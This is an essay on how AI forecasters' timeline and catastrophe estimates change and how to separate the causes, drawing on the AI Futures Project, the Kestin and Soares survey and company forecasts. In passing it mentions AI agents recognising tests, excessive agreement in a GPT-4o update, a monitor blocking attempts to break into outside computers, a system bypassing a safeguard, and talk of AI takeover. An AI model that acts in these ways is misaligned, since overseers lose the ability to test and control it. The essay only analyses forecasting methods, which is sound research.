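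California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and report certain serious incidents to the state. A company that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to write less in them. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

They also warn against relying on accidents as the main source of learning. Aviation became safer as investigators learned from one crash after another, but some AI disasters might be too large or too hard to reverse for that approach. Smaller incidents are therefore more valuable, since they may be the only ones a company can learn from in time.

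Developers have added tests in response to incidents more readily than they have changed their risk estimates. OpenAI began testing for excessive agreement after the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic now includes scenarios based on real incidents in its alignment tests. Such tests can catch a repeat of a known problem, but they are less useful if the next group of agents behaves differently or can tell that the scenario is a test.

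## What besides deployment could explain a revision?

By late 2026, forecasters had plenty of experience with AI to draw on, from coding agents that earned billions of dollars a year to the Hugging Face breach. But those who changed their minds had probably also read new arguments, talked to other forecasters and corrected mistakes in their own reasoning. A published forecast can also change when nobody's opinion has. Attributing a revision to deployment therefore requires ruling out these other causes, or at least estimating their effects.

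### Different people answer

The median AI researcher in 2023 gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. In March 2026, at a Harvard event for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the median answer to nearly the same question was between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports both figures. The people who attended were probably already more worried than most. They were also told to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference.

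The same problem affects surveys on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 70% of American voters agreed in July 2023, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024, and 93% of the people at the book event before it began. The fall and later rise could reflect differences between these groups. Kestin and Soares suggest that concern may also have grown as AI advanced, but these figures can't show whether it did, because each comes from a different group.

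The remedy is a matched panel, which Kestin and Soares used for the event itself. Of about 180 attendees, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, and the main analysis includes only the 89 who answered both times. The 40 who answered only the first time might have left because the discussion didn't impress them. A researcher can at least check whether their first answers resembled everyone else's.

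### The question changes

A forecaster who switches to an easier milestone will give an earlier date even if her opinion hasn't changed. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project's main milestone was a superhuman coder, which it defines as an AI as productive as an AI company whose programmers were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each. By January 2026 the group was giving dates for AC, which is somewhat easier to reach. Lifland's move from 2030 for a superhuman coder to 2032 for AC therefore understates how much later he had come to expect the same level of ability. In November the group led with SAR, which comes after AC.

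AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) also gives both men's medians for a fixed milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Lifland's median moved about three and a half years later and Kokotajlo's about two and a half. Their medians for the coding milestones moved by only one to two years. Some of the difference reflects a real change in their views, because both also came to expect slower progress after coding is automated.

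Newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing different statistics. The Guardian and others compared 2027, which had been the group's most likely single year, with a median from its new model. They also attributed that median to Kokotajlo, although the group's website was showing results for Lifland's settings. HotNews.ro's report of a move from 2027 to the early 2030s came from the Guardian's story.

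A change in the conditions attached to a forecast is harder to notice. Until August 2026, the group's documentation implied that its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, although some members had been assuming no slowdown. The group then settled on dates that assume none. Suppose a forecaster gives AC a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows it down, and a 25% chance that somebody will delay it past that date. Her overall forecast is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%. If she publishes the 60% figure instead, she will seem to have become much more confident.

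The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem with its expert panel. Its first surveys described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each as the closest match to reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist who was certain that 23% of her colleagues would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as one who thought the share could be anything from zero to half. Readers pointed this out, and the Institute corrected its report. If it had later asked for a probability and received 10%, anyone relying on the first version would have mistaken the change in the question for a large change in the experts' views.

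Keeping the wording fixed avoids all of these problems, but a bad question sometimes has to be replaced. In that case, the organisers can randomly assign half of the panel to the old question and half to the new one. The difference between the two halves' answers shows how much of the apparent revision is due to the wording.

### The model changes

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind its timeline forecasts. With every input set to Lifland's median, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. The group estimated how much each change to the model contributed to this difference of nearly five years. Kokotajlo and colleagues listed their reasons for the April 2026 revision but didn't estimate how many years each one accounted for.

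| Kind of reason | December 2025: five years later | April 2026: about a year and a half earlier |
|---|---|---|
| New method | AI speeds up research less before the milestone (about 2 years); experiments need computing power (about 1 year) | None among the main reasons |
| New measurements | 80% time horizons grew more slowly than predicted (0.6 years) | A new version of METR's task suite; results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
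| New judgement | Slower future growth in computing power and staff (about 1 year); other changes to the inputs (about 0.4 years) | More analysis of the doubling time; AC needs a one-year time horizon instead of three years |

About three of the five years came from changes in method. The old model did not account for research getting harder as the easy ideas run out. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the milestone.

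The categories overlap, since a projection of computing power rests partly on data and METR's new suite is both a new method and a new measurement. But deployment explains very little of the December change under any reasonable division of the categories. Even the 0.6 years comes from tests, and the group notes that this figure leaves out Claude Opus 4.5's good result at 50% success.

Kokotajlo's experience of AI seems to have weighed against a later date. After a year of rapid progress in coding agents, his intuition was that AC couldn't be more than five years away, but he moved his date later because he trusted the model more than his intuition. Lifland's own forecast moved by much less than five years because he had never fully trusted the old model.

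The time-horizon formula gives a rough idea of how much each reason mattered in Kokotajlo's April revision. From a starting horizon of about 3 hours, his old assumptions (a doubling every 5.5 months and a three-year requirement) imply a wait of 60 months. His new ones (4 months and one year) imply 37. The faster doubling accounts for 14 to 16 months of the 23-month difference, depending on which assumption one changes first, and the lower requirement accounts for the rest. His median moved a little less, because the full model has many other parts.

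Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because of the "impressiveness" of Opus 4.6. Of the main reasons for the change, only this one could reflect what the model was like to use. The group mentioned Claude Code's revenue as supporting evidence but didn't list it as a cause.

Part of the April revision may also have been overdue. In December, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected to move in that direction within a few months, but he kept his median at the model's estimate. By the averaging rule, he should have made the expected part of that move immediately.

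Forecasters don't always separate the causes of their own revisions. In July 2025 Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and "downlift". By "downlift" he presumably meant METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced programmers down, which is evidence from real work. He didn't say how much of the two-year change was due to it.

A group can separate the effect of a new method from the effect of new evidence by running its old model on the new data and its new model on the old data. Lifland and colleagues did part of this in November 2026. They filtered the existing model's simulated futures, so the change in the model's dates came from METR's estimate.

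### Arguments and publicity arrive too

People often try a new model in the same week that they read alarming essays about it. The Harvard event shows the effect of argument without a new model to try. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent about 13 minutes summarising the case that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

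Kestin and Soares asked for the probability of catastrophe before and after, with the same wording and the same seven ranges to choose from. The average answer, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| Knew the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
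| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject.)

The groups started with similar estimates, so the event moved newcomers most. We would expect this if people were responding to the arguments, because those who had heard them before had less to learn. The only two self-described experts who changed their answers both moved down. If each was equally likely to move up or down, there is a 25% chance that both would move down, so this is very weak evidence that such discussions reassure experts.

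The study had no comparison group, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. People may have felt some pressure to agree with him, although their answers were anonymous. He and Kestin argue that people were really updating their beliefs, because those whose estimates shifted also tended to become more confident, but a persuasive bad argument could also shift estimates and raise confidence.

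Even so, about an hour of discussion moved this audience by six points on average. A rise of that size after a much-discussed release is therefore poor evidence that using the model changed anyone's mind. METR's November report was also much discussed. According to thezvi, Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, gave three days of talks about the situation and recorded an interview with Patel in which he said AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. Someone who became more worried that week could have been reacting to METR's evidence or to Christiano's interpretation of it.

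A researcher could separate the effect of using a new system from the effect of the commentary about it by giving some people access to the system without the commentary, giving others the commentary without the system, and comparing how much each group revises its expectations.

### Forecasters read one another

Forecasters also treat each other's opinions as evidence, and Lifland and Kokotajlo have been unusually open about this. In the AI Futures Project's record of their past forecasts, Lifland's AGI median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He doesn't remember exactly why, but thinks it was partly from spending a lot of time around people with earlier dates. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028, mainly because an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic convinced him. That August he gave a median of the end of 2029 after what he called a good conversation with Greenblatt.

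There is nothing irrational about this, since the opinion of a well-informed person is evidence. The mistake is to count several people who have influenced each other as several independent judgments. If n forecasters are equally reliable and the correlation between the errors of any two is r, their average is as good as that of:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent forecasters

With a correlation of 0.6, ten forecasters are worth 1.6 independent ones. Adding more helps very little, because even a thousand would be worth less than 1.7.

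Nobody has measured this correlation for the forecasters who brought their dates forward in November, but it is probably high. Mother Jones describes the groups most worried about extinction as a small world and notes that Cotra and Christiano are married. The forecasters also relied on the same METR report, which Lifland and colleagues call the biggest source of their revision. If METR misjudged the redacted evidence, most of the new dates will be wrong in the same direction.

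The best remedy is to collect forecasts privately before people confer, then collect them again afterwards. The first set shows how much they agreed independently, and comparing it with the second shows how much they converged. Saeri and colleagues' survey of AI risks suits this comparison because the experts gave their first answers before seeing anyone else's reasoning.

### Companies have reasons to name a date

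A company's forecast is also a message to investors, possible recruits and governments. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by early 2027. The forecast was part of its case for government action in a submission on AI policy.

It is hard to tell how strongly Anthropic believed this prediction. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* found that some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", seemed to imply a probability above 50%, but that the intended figure was unclear. The post's author expected the prediction to be clearly wrong by mid-2027. A company that never gives a probability can sound more or less confident depending on the audience, and outsiders may mistake the difference for a revision.

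Readers can also mistake a target for a forecast. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had an internal goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and might completely fail to meet it. If OpenAI later moved the goal to 2027, it might do so because it expected faster progress or because it wanted its staff to hurry.

Company leaders' early dates don't seem to reflect the general view in the AI industry. In its first three surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, policy experts and people working in the AI industry. Only 7.8% of the differences between pairs of groups were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The leaders may have more to gain from an early date. They may also know more than the industry panelists, since only 20 of those 76 panelists worked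 at a leading AI company and many of the 20 may not have seen their company's best models.

An outsider can treat a company's forecast like any other observation. Suppose she gives AGI within two years a 20% chance. She thinks a chief executive would publicly predict it 90% of the time if it were coming, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because he needs to raise money either way. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so his prediction should raise her estimate only to 27%. Kokotajlo and colleagues likewise give a little weight to company researchers who expect automated research soon. They point out that if nobody at the companies expected AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

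Statements deserve more weight when a company gives something up to make them. OpenAI gave up sales when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so that decision is better evidence of concern than a warning in a speech would be. Outsiders can also compare public forecasts with private staff surveys or the company's spending.

Outside assessments don't fully solve the problem. Mother Jones reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but that access is still at the company's discretion. METR's estimate would be more convincing if the company couldn't end the arrangement, though this doesn't show that the estimate was biased.

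### A warning can prevent what it predicts

An observer who forgets about a safeguard will lower their risk estimate too much when nothing goes wrong. Suppose safety testers say that a model has a 20% chance of causing serious damage if a company releases it, and a sceptic says 1%. The company adds a safeguard that cuts the risk by 90%, whichever estimate is right, and nothing goes wrong. The chance of that outcome was 98% if the testers were right and 99.9% if the sceptic was, so the likelihood ratio in the sceptic's favour is only 1.02. Without the safeguard, the same outcome would have given a ratio of about 1.24.

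Because the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, nobody will ever learn what a public release that October would have done. The lack of damage is therefore evidence neither that the worry was excessive nor that shelving the release prevented a disaster.

Forecast dates have the same problem. Lifland and colleagues published their forecast of SAR in 2027 together with a call for companies to pause or slow down. If companies do slow down and SAR doesn't arrive, the forecast will be untested, because it assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". But the group's summary didn't specify how large a slowdown would count as substantial. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted weeks, and people could argue for years about whether similar pauses in 2027 were enough to excuse a missed forecast.

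Someone whose warning doesn't come true can always say that it prevented the harm, whether or not anyone listened. To make that claim testable, she has to state in advance what she expects if nobody acts and which actions would change her forecast. Others can then compare her forecast with what happened at developers that ignored the warning. The safeguard's records may also help. If a monitor blocked 200 attempts to break into outside computers, the danger was real. If it blocked none in a year and tests showed that it worked, the warning was probably exaggerated.

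### A study that could isolate deployment

A researcher could test the effect of deployment directly by recruiting a panel and randomly choosing who gets to use a new AI system first. Everyone would be exposed to the same news, so a difference between the groups would mostly reflect use of the system.

Before anyone had access to the system, each panelist would give her probability of AC by several fixed years and a separate probability of a defined catastrophe. She would also say what she would forecast if the system finished a month-long project without help, or if it bypassed a safeguard while trying to finish it. The organisers would then have half the panel use the system in their own work for three months, and repeat the questions to everyone before giving the other half access. Panelists would not see each other's answers in the meantime.

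The organisers could also invite a random half of each group to a debate like the one at Harvard. Comparing the resulting four groups would show how much using the system, attending the debate, and doing both each changed people's views.

The study would need a fairly large panel. Suppose panelists' revisions have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect of using the system. The standard formula gives:

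people in each half = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 ÷ 5)² ≈ 141

This means about 282 people in total, slightly more than the 264 in the Forecasting Research Institute's matched panel. Detecting whether the debate changed the effect of using the system would take roughly four times as many people.

The average effect could also be zero even if the system changed many people's minds. Epoch AI makes this point in its analysis of the forecasts for 2025, saying that the results gave forecasters as a whole little reason to revise their views but might give some individuals good reason to. A panelist who had expected the system to fail and one who had expected it to succeed easily should move in opposite directions. The researcher could use the forecasts recorded in advance to check whether each person moved as she had said she would.

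Researchers have already tried most parts of this study design separately. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute collected conditional forecasts from 18 people in a pilot, but the conditions were mostly about test results. The Institute has a matched panel, and Kestin and Soares used fixed wording but had no comparison group. METR's trial with programmers and Hong and colleagues' trial with biology novices assigned AI at random, but they measured task performance rather than expectations about AGI.

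Kokotajlo made a simpler conditional forecast about his own views. In December 2025 he wrote that he would treat it as evidence for earlier dates if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and as evidence for later dates if it doubled or less. Revenue then grew faster than his upper figure, and he moved his dates earlier. But he had specified only the direction of the change, so nobody can check whether he moved them by the right amount.

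The hardest part would be keeping the two groups different, because anyone can now use a good coding agent. The system would have to be clearly better than what the public has, so a developer would have to cooperate. Developers often give a few customers early access anyway. If one developer chose some of those customers by lottery and a researcher surveyed both winners and losers, the study would need little else. It still couldn't measure the effect of a major accident, since everyone would hear about it at once.
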